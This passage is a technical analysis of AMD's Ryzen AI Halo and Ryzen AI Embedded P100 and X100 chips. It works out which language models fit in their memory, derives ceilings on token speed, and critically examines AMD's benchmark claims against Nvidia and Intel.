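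AMD's footnote for the 200-billion-parameter figure describes a test on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The GPU can use more of the shared memory on Ubuntu than on Windows, and AMD has described all 128 GB as accessible for AI work. A 200-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 100 GB, which is just over the 96 GB that Windows users can reserve but well under 128 GB. Sources differ on the exact limit. Mujtaba, in *AMD Pushes Ryzen AI MAX 400 ‘Gorgon Halo’ to 192GB Memory*, gives 112 GB for the older chips, which would also be enough.

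The number of bits per parameter accounts for the rest of the gap. At exactly 4 bits, 96 GB would hold 192 billion parameters, so the 128 billion figure for Windows is closer to a comfortable maximum than a hard limit. A model of that size fits with a long conversation, or in a more accurate format. The 5-bit version of Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, takes up 88.3 GB. Fitting 200 billion parameters requires the most compact format possible and nearly all of the system's memory.

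AMD's evidence for the larger figure, 200 billion parameters, is thin. The only open-weight model it names in the footnote is GPT-OSS 120B, and it says only that 200 billion parameters "require 128GB of unified memory". When AMD compared the Halo with Nvidia's DGX Spark in May 2026, the largest model in the test had 122 billion parameters. AMD also calculated the 300 billion figure for the newer chips, using 160 GB of graphics memory and 4-bit quantisation, and its footnote doesn't mention a model that anyone ran. Both figures are plausible as arithmetic, but 120 to 130 billion parameters is a safer assumption about what the first Halo can run in practice.

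### Which models fit

The next table applies these limits to particular models. The sizes are for the parameters alone and come from the formula above where no file size is available. Besides the models already mentioned, the table includes Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, for which AMD announced support in August 2026, and three large models that Chinese companies released in 2024 and 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

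| Model | Bits per parameter | Size | First Halo, Windows (96 GB for the GPU) | Second Halo (160 GB for the GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 54 GB | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.2 | 61 GB | Fits | Fits |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4.9 | 74 GB | Fits | Fits |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 4.7 | 75 GB | Fits | Fits |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 8 | 122 GB | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 8 | 128 GB | Doesn't fit | Fits |
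| Qwen3 235B | 4.8 | 141 GB | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 4 | 336 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Linux changes little in the first Halo's column, because the three models that fit only the second machine need at least 122 GB. That would leave at most 6 GB of the first Halo's memory for everything else.

The first Halo can run open models of about 120 billion parameters, and small ones like Qwen3.8 27B without quantisation. The second can also run models of about 150 to 300 billion parameters, and it can run 120-billion-parameter models at 8 bits, which loses much less accuracy than 4. It can also keep two models of that size loaded at once, such as GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 122B, which together take up 135 GB. This is useful for agents that give different jobs to different models, although two models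 running at the same time have to share the memory bandwidth.

Both have too little memory for the largest open-weight models. Fitting DeepSeek-V3 into 160 GB would require storing it at 1.9 bits per parameter, and Kimi K2 would need 1.3. Compression that strong seriously damages most models. The same limit applies to any newer flagship with 600 billion parameters or more, so an owner who wants the best open model available will usually still need a server or a cloud service.

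### The ceiling on token generation

For a single user, the ceiling is the memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per token.

Take a dense model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen3.8 27B, at 4 bits:

1. The parameters take up 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB.
2. The model is dense, so the machine reads all 13.5 GB for every token.
3. On the first Halo, 256 ÷ 13.5 gives a ceiling of 19 tokens per second. On the second, 273 ÷ 13.5 gives 20.

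At 16 bits, the same model takes up four times as much memory, and its maximum speed on the first Halo drops to 4.7 tokens per second. This unquantised version fits easily, but most people would find it too slow to use.

GPT-OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token:

1. The file averages 61 ÷ 116.8 = 0.52 bytes per parameter.
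2. Each token requires 5.1 billion × 0.52 bytes, or about 2.7 GB.
3. The ceiling is 96 tokens per second on the first Halo and 103 on the second.

A model more than four times as large can thus run five times as fast. The maximum speed for GPT-OSS is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI compressed only the experts to about 4 bits. It kept other parts at higher precision, and every token uses those parts.

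This is also why the second Halo's extra memory suits mixture-of-experts models much better than dense ones. A dense model that filled the full 160 GB could generate at most 1.7 tokens per second, slower than most people read. Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 22 billion parameters per token, which take up about 13 GB at 4.8 bits each, so it could generate at most about 21 tokens per second.

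Multi-token prediction is one way around this limit. The model predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, reading the parameters once for the whole group. If each reading yields three tokens on average, the ceiling for the 27-billion-parameter model rises from 19 to 57 tokens per second. AMD used this technique in its August 2026 test of Qwen3.8 27B. Results from such tests can exceed the ceiling for one-token-at-a-time generation, and they aren't comparable with results from tests that generate tokens that way.

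### The ceiling on prompt processing

For prompt processing, the limit is arithmetic. Each parameter that a token uses requires one multiplication and one addition, so the ceiling is

tokens per second ≤ peak operations per second ÷ (2 × parameters used per token)

AMD quotes a peak of 60 TFLOPS for the first Halo's GPU, at 16-bit precision, and 61 for the second's in AMD's *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*. These figures follow from the hardware in the same way as the NPU's TOPS. The 40 graphics units contain 2,560 small calculating units, or shaders, and each can do eight 16-bit operations per clock cycle:

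2,560 × 8 × 2.9 billion cycles per second ≈ 59 trillion operations per second

At the 495's graphics clock of 3.0 GHz, the result is 61 trillion operations per second. Real programs will reach only part of this, as with the NPU.

For the dense 27-billion model, 60 trillion operations per second divided by 54 billion operations per token gives about 1,100 tokens per second. GPT-OSS 120B uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so the same calculation gives about 5,900. Processing a 50,000-token document would therefore take at least 45 seconds with the dense model and at least 8.5 seconds with GPT-OSS. Quantisation doesn't shorten these times much, because programs often convert the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying.

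The formula's ceiling for GPT-OSS is too high because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. Programs process a prompt in batches, and they reach the arithmetic limit only when the calculations for a batch take longer than reading the parameters. For the dense model at 4 bits, a batch of about 60 tokens is enough. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so a batch of a few hundred tokens uses nearly all of them and the machine has to read almost the whole 61 GB. That takes 0.24 seconds, enough time for the GPU to process 1,400 tokens in theory. With batches of 500 tokens, the ceiling is therefore about 2,100 tokens per second, a little over a third of the formula's result.

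Long inputs slow both models further, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes extra arithmetic. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text, and the formula doesn't include it.

The work determines which of the two limits matters more. AMD's cost comparison with cloud services assumes ten input tokens for each output token, a typical pattern for agents that reread their files and notes. At that ratio, the first Halo would still spend 86% of its time generating if it ran GPT-OSS at both theoretical limits. With batches of 500 tokens, the share falls to about 69%. If inputs were a hundred times as long as the answers, the Halo would spend most of its time reading.

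### Predictions for the tests

The ceilings for one user, with one token per reading of the parameters, are:

| | Dense 27B at 4 bits | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Token generation, first Halo | 19 per second | 96 per second |
| Token generation, second Halo | 20 per second | 103 per second |
| Prompt processing, first Halo | 1,100 per second | 5,900 per second (2,100 in batches of 500) |
| Prompt processing, second Halo | 1,130 per second | 6,000 per second (2,200 in batches of 500) |

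Measured speeds should fall below these figures, by a wider margin for GPT-OSS than for the dense model. AMD's first published test of GPT-OSS on a Max+ 395, in August 2025, reached up to 30 tokens per second. That was less than a third of the ceiling, which left a lot of room for better software to increase the speed.

By the same arithmetic, the second Halo should generate text no more than 7% faster than the first when running the same model. A well-cooled 388 should match a 395. A competing computer with similar bandwidth but a faster GPU should read long prompts much faster and write answers at about the same speed.

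## The Ryzen AI Embedded chips for cars, factories and robots

Manufacturers build embedded processors permanently into machines other than PCs, such as car dashboards, packaging lines and ultrasound scanners. AMD's embedded chips reuse its laptop silicon, with Krackan Point in the smaller P100 models, Strix Point in the larger ones and Strix Halo in the X100 series. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Announces Zen 5-based Ryzen AI Embedded P100 Family of Chips* (2026), they differ from the laptop chips less in hardware than in reliability and support.

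### What an embedded chip has to withstand

The P100 comes in the same 25 by 40 mm package as the laptop chips, and board makers solder it in place. Soldering saves space, and in a machine such as a forklift it also removes the risk of vibration shaking the chip out of a socket.

The standard versions work from 0 to 105 °C and the industrial ones from −40 to 105 °C. These are temperatures inside the silicon, which is hotter than the air around it, so the machine can't operate in 105 °C air. The board maker congatec, for example, rates its X100 module for −40 to 85 °C.

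AMD advertises ten years of round-the-clock operation, but its tables list 2.5 years as standard and up to ten as "extended". AMD says manufacturers choose between reliability modes in the chip's startup settings. If the 2.5 years also means continuous use, it equals seven and a half years at eight hours a day, which is long enough for a laptop but not for a factory. Such modes usually lower voltages and clock speeds to reduce wear, so a chip set to last ten years may not reach its advertised top speed.

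Long-term supply also matters, because a company that has certified a medical device doesn't want to redesign it when a chip is discontinued. AMD says customers can order the six-core P132 through 2036.

The last requirement is predictable timing. A pause of a few milliseconds does no harm on a laptop, but a robot arm that gets a command that late may overshoot. AMD therefore tunes the firmware of its embedded chips for consistency, while its PC firmware favours total throughput. ServeTheHome's *AMD's Physical AI Plans Come Into Focus* (2026) reported that the X100 starts to respond to a signal from a device within 7 microseconds under Linux. In its July announcement of robot modules with this chip, AMD (2026) cited a Bosch Rexroth controller that made 8,000 control decisions per second, or one every 125 microseconds. A 7-microsecond delay would use less than 6% of that time.

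### The P100 series

AMD (2026) launched six P100 models in January, with four or six CPU cores. In March, AMD (2026) added six more with eight to twelve. The table combines the standard and industrial versions, following the full list in CNX Software's *AMD Ryzen AI Embedded P100 series expands* (2026):

| Model | Announced | CPU cores | Top clock | Graphics units | NPU TOPS | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
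| P121 | January | 4 | 4.4 GHz | 2 | 30 | Standard, industrial |
| P132 | January | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 4 | 50 | Standard, industrial |
| P122a | January | 4 | 3.65 GHz | 4 | 30 | Automotive |
| P132a | January | 6 | 3.65 GHz | 4 | 50 | Automotive |
| P164 | March | 8 | 5.0 GHz | 12 | 50 | Standard, industrial |
| P174 | March | 10 | 5.0 GHz | 12 | 50 | Standard, industrial |
| P185 | March | 12 | 5.1 GHz | 16 | 50 | Standard, industrial |

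Most of the chips run at 15 to 54 watts. The automotive chips have narrower power ranges and lower clock speeds, and they meet AEC-Q100, the car industry's reliability standard for chips.

Only the January models have two 10-gigabit Ethernet ports with time-sensitive networking, which guarantees when urgent messages arrive. ServeTheHome was surprised by the ports, since no consumer chip with this silicon offers them, and wondered whether the design had always included them. The March models lack them, so a customer who needs both twelve cores and this kind of network has to add a separate controller.

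AMD's press release lists only "Zen 5" cores, but its product brief lists "Zen 5/5c", a mixture of full-size and compact cores. When the larger models came out, heise online's *AMD Ryzen AI Embedded P100* (2026) noted that AMD hadn't disclosed how many of each they contain. The mixture matters for timing. AMD's *Uniform x86 Cores for Real-Time AI* argues that moving a task between different types of core changes its speed and available cache, which makes the time it takes less predictable. AMD makes this argument in favour of the X100, whose cores are all full-size, but it applies to the P100 too. Designers can avoid the problem by tying each critical task to a particular core.

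### What the 50, 59 and 80 TOPS count

AMD advertised the P100 with "up to 50 AI TOPS" in January and "up to 80 system TOPS" in March. The first figure covers only the NPU, which didn't get faster, and the second covers the whole chip. According to AMD's product brief, the January chips reach 59 TOPS for the whole chip. The March figure is 36% higher, which matches the increase AMD claimed that month.

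The GPU accounts for most of the rest. With 64 shaders in every graphics unit, the formula used for the Halo's GPU gives:

P132: 256 × 8 × 2.8 billion cycles per second ≈ 6 trillion operations per second

P185: 1,024 × 8 × 2.9 billion cycles per second ≈ 24 trillion operations per second

Adding the NPU's 50 TOPS gives 56 and 74 TOPS. The remaining 3 and 6 TOPS presumably come from the CPU cores, of which the P185 has twice as many. A single program is unlikely to use all three processors at their peak at once, so the total is even more theoretical than an ordinary TOPS rating.

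AMD's other March comparisons don't all use the same baseline chip. The claim of "up to 2x" the CPU cores compares twelve cores with the P132's six. The claim of "up to 8x" the GPU computing power is true only against the P121, the weakest model. Against the P132, the figure is about 4x.

For language models, the extra cores and graphics units help mainly with processing the input. AMD says the larger chips can handle Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, which also accepts images. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 5.5 GB. Memory bandwidth limits its output to at most 23 tokens per second on the P132, which has 128 GB per second, and 25 on the P185, which has 137 GB per second.

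### An example: one controller for a packaging line

Factories have traditionally used separate computers for motor control, camera inspection and the operator's screen. AMD proposes to combine them in one industrial PC. The software that makes this possible is Xen, an open-source hypervisor, meaning a program that divides one computer among several operating systems and keeps them apart. On a packaging line with a six-core P132i, the work could be divided like this:

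1. Xen starts first. It gives two CPU cores to FreeRTOS, a small operating system for real-time control, and the other four to Linux and Windows.
2. FreeRTOS runs the control loop. At fixed intervals it reads the positions of the motors, calculates a correction and sends new commands. These are short calculations that depend on one another, so they belong on the CPU.
3. The commands leave through an Ethernet port with time-sensitive networking. All the devices share a clock, and the network reserves time slots for urgent messages, so a large video file can't hold up a motor command.
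4. Linux receives the camera images. The GPU corrects and aligns them, because the same operation applies to millions of pixels, and also draws the operator's screen.
5. The NPU runs an object-detection model such as YOLOv12 on every image. This work never stops, so low power use matters more than peak speed. When the model finds a crooked package, Linux tells FreeRTOS to eject it.
6. Windows runs the factory's existing record-keeping program. If it crashes, the motors carry on.

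A car's dashboard works in much the same way. Linux can draw the speedometer while Android runs navigation and music, so the speedometer keeps working if the music app freezes. AMD suggests using the NPU for voice control with small language models. AMD describes the design as capable of ASIL-B, the second-lowest of the car industry's four safety levels. That level suits instrument displays, but steering and braking generally need a higher level.

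Xen can reserve cores and memory for each operating system, but the systems still share memory bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore has to test the control loop while the cameras and AI models are running at full load.

### The X100 series

The X100 has three models. The X168 has 8 CPU cores and 32 graphics units, the X188 has 12 cores and 32 units, and the X199 has 16 cores and 40 units. They correspond to the three original Strix Halo PC chips, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *AMD's new X100 chip lineup puts Strix Halo into robots*, and not to the Max+ 392 and 388, which have larger GPUs.

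For all three chips, AMD lists a 50 TOPS NPU, up to 128 GB of memory and a power range of 45 to 120 watts, with a nominal setting of 55 watts. Each has an industrial version that works down to −40 °C. The table lists 32 MB for the largest cache on the industrial X188i, half as much as on the standard X188. That may be a misprint, since the two otherwise differ only in temperature range.

The memory bandwidth is 273 GB per second, as in the second Ryzen AI Halo, so the same ceilings on token generation apply. AMD also repeats its claim of support for models with more than 200 billion parameters, but congatec's *AMD Ryzen AI Embedded X100 Series* lists 96 GB as the maximum its X100 module can allot to the GPU. That is the same limit as on a 128 GB Windows PC, and slightly too little for a model of that size.

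congatec rates the GPU at 59 TOPS for 8-bit integers, in addition to the NPU's 50. The match with the small P100's 59 is a coincidence, because that figure covers an entire chip. The X100's GPU is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

In a mobile robot, AMD would put navigation, route planning and motion control on the CPU. The GPU would combine the camera feeds, map the surroundings and run vision-language-action models, which turn images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The NPU would detect objects and people.

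### AMD's performance claims and their footnotes

AMD published most of the X100 claims in July, when AMD formally launched the series at its Advancing AI event. The next table sets the main claims for both series beside the method AMD gives in its footnotes:

| Claim | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| P100: 35% faster graphics | Ryzen Embedded V2A46, an older AMD chip | Test on AMD's reference boards, with scores of 106 and 78.6 |
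| P100: up to 2.2 times the CPU performance | The same | Estimate |
| P100: up to 3 times the AI inference performance | Ryzen Embedded 8000 | Division of the NPU ratings, 50 by 16 |
| X100: 2.1 times the CPU performance, 1.7 times the graphics | Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | Measurement for AMD, projection for Intel |
| X100: 3.5 times the token generation, first token 1.4 times as fast | The same | Measurement of both |
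| X100: 1.7 times the speed in ultrasound imaging | Nvidia RTX 4000 SFF Ada, a compact graphics card | Measurement of both |
| X100: 1.3 times the speed with robot models | Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | AMD's test, described as "projected" |
| X100: up to 3.4 times the real-time reliability | Nvidia Jetson Thor | Test that AMD commissioned |
| X100: up to 2.3 times as many AI agents at once | The same | Model calculation that AMD commissioned |

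The P100 figures are the weakest. AMD claims "up to a 2.2x multi-thread and single-thread performance boost", but its footnote gives 2.25x for multi-thread and 1.84x for single-thread performance. Its claim about AI inference wasn't based on running an AI model.

For the comparisons with Intel's CPU and graphics, AMD measured its own chip at 45 watts. It measured the Intel laptop at 30 watts and scaled the results up using factors from public benchmarks. The scaling could be accurate, but a large part of each result depends on it.

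The token generation result doesn't have this problem, since AMD ran the same six model files on both machines. But the X100's lead is larger than its memory alone would explain. Its memory connection is twice as wide as an ordinary laptop chip's, which accounts for only a factor of about two. AMD used the Vulkan version of the test program on both machines, and software written specifically for Intel's GPU might narrow the gap.

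All the X100 comparisons in the table that were measured on running hardware used a Max+ 395 set to the X199's specifications. The Max+ 395 is a fair substitute for measuring speed because the silicon is the same, but these tests don't show how the finished chip behaves at −40 °C or after eight years of continuous use.

In its announcement of the robot modules, AMD also promises 8,000 control decisions per second "while simultaneously" running a vision-language-action model in under 100 milliseconds, but the footnote doesn't support the combined claim. It describes one benchmark of the CPU with the Bosch Rexroth controller and another of the GPU by a company called embedL, with no mention of running them together.

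### Nvidia's Jetson Thor and the forklift test

Both series compete with embedded versions of Intel's Panther Lake chips. In robotics, the main rival is Nvidia's Jetson line of small computer modules. The most powerful module is the Jetson T5000, which Nvidia also sells in a developer kit called Jetson AGX Thor. In the table, Thor's memory and GPU details come from Antmicro's *Testing AI models on Jetson Thor with Kenning* (2025), and its speed and power figures come from Ouellette's *How does NVIDIA's Jetson Thor compare with other robot brains* (2025). The rest of the Nvidia column comes from AMD's *From Benchmarks to Behavior* (2026).

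| | AMD X199i | Nvidia Jetson T5000 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 x86 cores, 32 threads | 14 Arm cores, 14 threads |
| GPU | 2,560 shaders | 2,560 shaders, 96 tensor cores |
| Memory | Up to 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Peak AI speed, trillion operations per second | GPU 59 at 16 or 8 bits, NPU 50 at 8 bits | 2,070 at 4 bits |
| Power | 45 to 120 W | Up to 130 W |
| Temperature range | −40 to 105 °C | −25 to 80 °C |
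| Continuous operation | Up to 10 years | 5 years |

The temperature ranges are closer than they look, because AMD's applies inside the chip and Nvidia's applies to the metal plate that carries heat away from the module.

Nvidia is far ahead in AI computing power. Its tensor cores only do matrix multiplication. If their speed halves each time the precision doubles, Thor would reach about 520 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, nine times as many as AMD's GPU. Nvidia's headline figures usually assume that the hardware can skip half the parameters because they are zero, but without that assumption the lead would still be more than fourfold. ServeTheHome expected reality to be "a bit less kind" to AMD than AMD's own comparison charts, for the same reason. AMD chose the older Orin, not Thor, for its comparison of robot models. AMD's *Built For What You Do Next* dismisses peak TOPS as "a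 theoretical marketing metric", although the company had advertised the P100 with such figures.

AMD's best evidence against Thor concerns timing. Open Navigation, which develops robot navigation software, built an open-source benchmark with AMD's sponsorship. As its founder describes it (Macenski, in *[Nav2] Open Navigation's Robotics Workload Benchmark Release*), an autonomous forklift picks up and delivers pallets in a 180,000-square-foot warehouse. The computer processes nine streams of sensor data and steers the forklift while Gemma 4, a vision-language model with 31 billion parameters, checks for hazards.

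Over ten missions, AMD's chip had up to 3.4 times better "real-time reliability", meaning its control loop missed fewer deadlines. It also had up to 1.6 times as much spare CPU capacity and answered more of the vision-language model questions. That last result is compatible with Nvidia's lead in computing power, because tensor cores do little to speed up a model limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

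The test supports AMD's argument that a robot needs a strong CPU as well as a fast GPU. However, the setup favoured AMD because the stand-in for the X100, a GMKtec mini-PC, ran at 120 watts, more than twice the chip's nominal 55. Many battery-powered robots couldn't spare that much power. The value of a 3.4-fold improvement also depends on how often the control loop missed its deadline before. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD builds physical AI around balanced compute* treats the figures as specific to this workload and not as a general ranking, which seems right. The code is public, so others can repeat the test at lower power.

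There are almost no independent tests of the P100 and X100 themselves. The closest is a demonstration by the same developer on a Max+ 395. Macenski, in *[Nav2] AMD Strix Halo Based SAM3 Semantic Navigation*, reported that the chip's GPU ran SAM3, a model that outlines the objects in an image, five to ten times per second and had capacity left for the robot's other tasks.

Nvidia's other advantage is software. By July, AMD had been working on its Robotics Software Suite for only about nine months, and ServeTheHome described it as the start of an effort that will take years. AMD says its conversion tool keeps about 75% of a program's CUDA code on average, but it measured this on 15 sample programs totaling 1,199 lines. A real robot's software is far larger and harder to convert.

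### Products and schedule

Several companies offer boards and modules with these chips for other manufacturers to build into their machines. congatec was among the first with its conga-TCRP1 module, which takes up to 96 GB of memory. CNX Software's *Congatec conga-TCRP1 COM Express Type 6 module* (2026) covered it in January, and congatec extended it to twelve cores in March. CNX Software's *SolidRun P100 COM Express Type 6 module features LPCAMM2 memory* (2026) describes a competing module and a small mainboard, the HoneyComb. Sapphire, Kontron and Advantech also have P100 products. For the X100, AMD named Arbor, congatec, iBase, IEI, Sapphire and Seavo as launch partners, and other companies will build AMD's own Kria AI module design under licence.

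In its January, March and July announcements, AMD named no carmaker or finished robot that uses either series. That isn't surprising so early, since cars and industrial machines take years to develop.

| Chips | Plan in January | Later announcements |
|---|---|---|
| P100, 4 to 6 cores | Samples available; production in the second quarter | AMD repeated the second-quarter date in March |
| P100, 8 to 12 cores | Samples in the first quarter | Samples available by 9 March; production expected in July |
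| X100 | Samples in the first half of the year | Samples since June; production expected in the fourth quarter |

AMD kept its January promises on samples, though it met the first-half deadline for the X100 only in June. In July, it said that production X100 chips, the Kria modules and a developer kit for robots should all be available by the end of 2026.

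## What AMD's own tests measured

Several of AMD's claims for its embedded chips are based on estimates, but for the laptops and the Halo, the company mostly tested actual machines. Its footnotes list the computers, programs and settings, usually in enough detail to work out what produced an advantage.

### Battery life

In its January release, AMD promised "multi-day battery life" for the Ryzen AI 400 series. The footnote describes two tests from November 2025, video playback and web browsing, with Windows in its "Power Efficiency" mode. The launch slides from AMD give the hours:

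| Chip | Laptop | Web browsing | Video playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 | Asus Zenbook S16 | 17 hours | 20 hours |
| Ryzen AI 7 450 | Asus Zenbook S14 | 18 hours | 23 hours |
| Ryzen AI 7 445 | Asus Zenbook S14 | 20 hours | 24 hours |

No laptop lasted more than 24 hours, so "multi-day" has to mean working days. Seventeen hours covers two eight-hour days of nothing but browsing.

Both tests leave the processor nearly idle. AMD ran them again in March and published fuller conditions in *AI Performance Built to Stay Ahead of Your Demands*. The laptop with the 445 had a 77 watt-hour battery and a screen set to 150 nits, a modest indoor brightness, and it played a video file stored on the machine. It again lasted 24 hours, this time in Balanced mode, so the power-saving mode probably didn't produce the January result. Using 77 watt-hours over 24 hours means the whole laptop, including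 the screen, averaged 3.2 watts. Browsing took 3.9 watts. AMD lists the chip at 28 watts, and at that rate the chip alone would empty the battery in under three hours. Running a language model for hours draws power much closer to 28 watts than to 3.

AMD's closing slide lists "24 Hours Battery Life" among performance claims for the HX 470, but that result came from a laptop with the six-core 445. The HX 470 laptop lasted 20 hours. AMD also measured most of those performance claims in "Best Performance" mode, so a buyer can't expect the advertised speed and battery life at the same time.

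### Multitasking and content creation

AMD claims that the HX 470 is 1.3 times as fast at multitasking and 1.7 times as fast at content creation as Intel's Core Ultra 9 288V. AMD ran both tests in December 2025, with the HX 470 in an Asus Zenbook S16 and the Intel chip in an HP OmniBook Ultra Flip. Both laptops had 32 GB of equally fast memory and ran in "Best Performance" mode, with the HX 470 at 28 watts and the Intel chip at 30 watts.

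Those settings look fair, but the choice of rival chip is more doubtful. The 288V is part of what Wccftech identifies as Lunar Lake, a generation Intel launched in 2024 for thin laptops. It has eight cores and eight threads, while the HX 470 has 12 cores and 24 threads. Intel launched its newer Panther Lake chips at the same CES. AMD's slides include Panther Lake in a chart of NPU ratings but not in the speed tests, perhaps because AMD couldn't yet buy a Panther Lake laptop.

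AMD tested multitasking by running Procyon Office, a benchmark that automates Microsoft's office programs, during a ten-person Teams video call with the camera and background blur on. The HX 470 led by 27% in PowerPoint, 29% in Outlook and 30% in Word and Excel. The test is realistic and the results are consistent, but they apply to people who work during video calls. A chip with three times as many threads also has an obvious advantage when two demanding programs run at once.

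The content creation figure is an average of six very different results:

| Program | Main task | HX 470's lead over the 288V |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci Resolve | Video editing | 5% |
| Photoshop | Photo editing | 21% |
| Cinebench | 3D rendering | 83% |
| Handbrake | Video conversion | 89% |
| 7-Zip | File compression | 110% |
| Blender | 3D rendering | 116% |

AMD's 71% average is correct, but no program's result was close to it. The HX 470 was about twice as fast in the last four programs, which can split their work among all available threads, and 13% faster on average in the two editing programs. 7-Zip isn't really a content creation program. A photographer can therefore expect something like the Photoshop result, and only people who render or convert video for long periods will see more than the advertised 1.7 times speedup.

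In March AMD tested the HX 470 against the Core Ultra 9 386H, a Panther Lake chip, and claimed a lead of "up to 14%" in content creation, compared with the earlier 71%. The newer rival may not account for the whole drop, because the set of programs was also different. According to Club386's *AMD launches Ryzen AI 400 Series chips for mobile and desktop*, AMD also claimed 30% better multithreaded performance and 50% faster 3D rendering than another Panther Lake chip, the Core Ultra X7 358H. Even on AMD's figures, the lead over Intel's current chips varies a great deal with the model and the program, so the 1.7 times from January is a poor guide to it.

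### AI on the laptops

The launch slides contain one speed test of the NPU, Procyon AI Vision, which runs six neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects and enlarging images. The HX 470 scored 1,938 and the Intel 288V scored 1,838, a lead of 5%. The HX 470's NPU is rated at 55 TOPS and Intel's at 48, a lead of 15%, so the measured lead was only about a third of the rated one. AMD's more prominent claim of "1.25x more NPU TOPS" uses the HX 475's 60 TOPS rating and is based only on a comparison of specifications.

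AMD also advertises that AI makes image creation 17 times faster, app building 5.5 times faster and document writing 2.3 times faster. Outside firms ran all three tests, which compared a person working with AI software to a person working without it. Building an app took 93 hours and 20 minutes by hand and 17 hours and 3 minutes with a coding assistant running on the laptop. None of the tests used a 400-series chip or a competitor's. In the image test, the person without AI had an older and slower laptop. The savings may well be real, but they are a reason to use an AI assistant, and someone using a cloud assistant on any recent laptop would get much of the same benefit.

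### Speed per dollar against the DGX Spark

AMD mainly compares the Halo with Nvidia's DGX Spark. Its main claim, on its product page, is "Leadership LLM Tok/Sec per $", which is the speed of token generation divided by the price of the machine.

AMD made this claim before the Halo had a price. On the day of the CES keynote, AMD (2026) published a December 2025 test of four language models in which a computer with the Max+ 395 produced 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the Spark. The computer was a Framework Desktop, another company's machine with the same chip as the Halo and 128 GB of memory. It cost $2,566, and the Spark cost $4,000. The price difference accounts for a factor of 1.56, so the Framework Desktop was about 9% faster on average.

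More Than Moore reported AMD's results for two of the models, which put its machine's performance per dollar at 1.5 times the Spark's with GPT-OSS 20B and 1.7 times with GPT-OSS 120B. Without the price difference, the ratios are 0.96 and 1.09, so the AMD machine was apparently a little slower than the Spark with the smaller model. More Than Moore thought the metric was a smart marketing choice for a chip that couldn't win on performance alone.

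In May 2026, AMD repeated the comparison with a pre-production Halo running Linux. The Halo led the Spark by 4% with Qwen 3.6 35B, 7% with GPT-OSS 120B, 12% with Qwen 3.5 122B and 14% with GLM 4.7 Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model.

These leads are a little surprising because the Spark has more memory bandwidth, 273 GB per second to the Halo's 256, and should therefore generate text up to 7% faster. AMD's advantage must come from how efficiently the software used each machine, and a software update from either company could change the results.

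Both tests also used very short inputs. In December the prompt was a single question about how long a dropped ball takes to reach the ground, and in May the context was 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. Prompt processing, where the Spark's faster GPU should help most, therefore hardly affected the results. Agents and programming assistants often work with tens of thousands of tokens. When AMD calculated the Halo's running costs, it assumed a context of 128,000 tokens and a prompt processing speed of 446 tokens per second. At that speed the Halo takes almost five minutes to process a full context before it generates the first word.

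The price used in the calculation affects the result more than the speed does. The table below uses GPT-OSS 120B and sets the Spark's speed at 100, which makes the Halo's 107. It assumes the Framework Desktop is as fast as the Halo because they have the same chip. The fourth machine is an Asus with the same Nvidia GB10 chip as the Spark. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* found the Asus at the same price as the Halo.

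| Machine | Price | Relative speed | Speed per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $4,699 | 100 | 21.3 |
| Asus Ascent GX10 | $3,999 | 100 | 25.0 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 | 107 | 26.8 |
| Framework Desktop | $2,566 (December 2025) | 107 | 41.7 |

In speed per dollar, the Framework Desktop beats the DGX Spark by 96% and the Halo beats it by 26%, although the Framework and the Halo both use the Max+ 395. Against the Asus, the Halo's advantage shrinks to the 7% difference in speed. The Asus has a 1 TB drive and the Halo has 2 TB, so the two aren't quite equivalent, but most of the Halo's advantage over the Spark still comes from which Nvidia-based computer AMD chose for the comparison. For buyers who care most about speed per dollar, the best choice is the cheapest machine with a Max+ 395, which at these prices was not the Halo.

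Tom's Hardware also objected that, for a developer whose time costs money, the more expensive Spark would soon pay for itself "because it keeps you waiting less". That judgement depends on long prompts, which AMD left out of its tests.

On the same page, AMD compares the Halo with an Apple Mac mini. AMD measured the Halo at 3.3 to 7.3 times the Mac's speed in nine programs that generate images, music or 3D models. Such work depends mainly on computing power, so the Halo's large GPU is an advantage. The Mac had the smaller of the two GPUs Apple offers with the M4 Pro chip, and AMD included no language models in this test.

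### The agent that writes a presentation

By the summer, AMD was arguing that token speed was the wrong thing to measure. *Designed for the Agentic Era*, which it published on 3 August 2026, reports a July test in which the Halo was "up to 34% faster" than the DGX Spark at "agent orchestration", meaning everything an agent does apart from running the language model.

AMD wrote the benchmark itself. An agent has to produce a presentation for a company's board, with a memo, charts and a list of sources, from 302 files on an imitation shared drive. Some of the files are outdated or contradict each other, and some are scans. The work goes roughly like this:

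1. The agent reads the files and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the scans into text.
2. It cuts the text into 801 pieces. A small neural network converts each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning.
3. The agent compares the embeddings to find the pieces relevant to the presentation.
4. Qwen 3.6 35B, running on the GPU, writes the documents.
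5. A program checks the result against fixed rules.

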